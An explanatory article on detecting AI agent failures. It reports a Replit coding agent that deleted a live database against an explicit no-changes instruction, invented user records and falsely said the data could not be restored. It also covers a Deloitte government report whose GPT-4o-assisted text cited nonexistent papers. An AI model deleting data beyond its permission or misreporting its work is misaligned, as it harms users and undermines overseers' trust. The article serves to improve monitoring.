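In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives. During the same project, it also filled a database with invented people. AgentStatus, which sells monitoring for agents, writes that monitoring showed no errors.

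Lemkin noticed the failure while still working on the app. The agent then made a second error, telling him he could not restore the deleted data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The earlier version of the database was better evidence than the agent's account of it, much as a receipt for a tool call is better evidence than an agent's claim to have made the call.

Two simple rules could have raised an alarm. The number of records in a live database should not suddenly fall to zero, and every user record should come from a sign-up. The invented users would fail the second rule because the provenance graph would link them only to the agent. AgentStatus argues that checks on the meaning of an agent's output can cut detection time to between 5 and 15 minutes, depending on how often they run. The shorter time would apply only to failures the checks can recognise.

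### Invented references in a government report

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. It reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

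Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, recognised that some references were false and alerted journalists, who reported the errors in August. In October, the department published a corrected version with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a system based on the language model GPT-4o. The false references probably came from the model, although it isn't clear whether the system was an agentic workflow. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

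The report had passed through both Deloitte and the department and had been public for weeks before Rudge noticed the false references. These references looked like provenance and were the reader's only record of where the claims came from. But no software had recorded them while the model was working, so nothing tied them to documents the model had read. A program that looked up every reference could have flagged the nonexistent papers before publication, but not a real paper that failed to support the sentence citing it.
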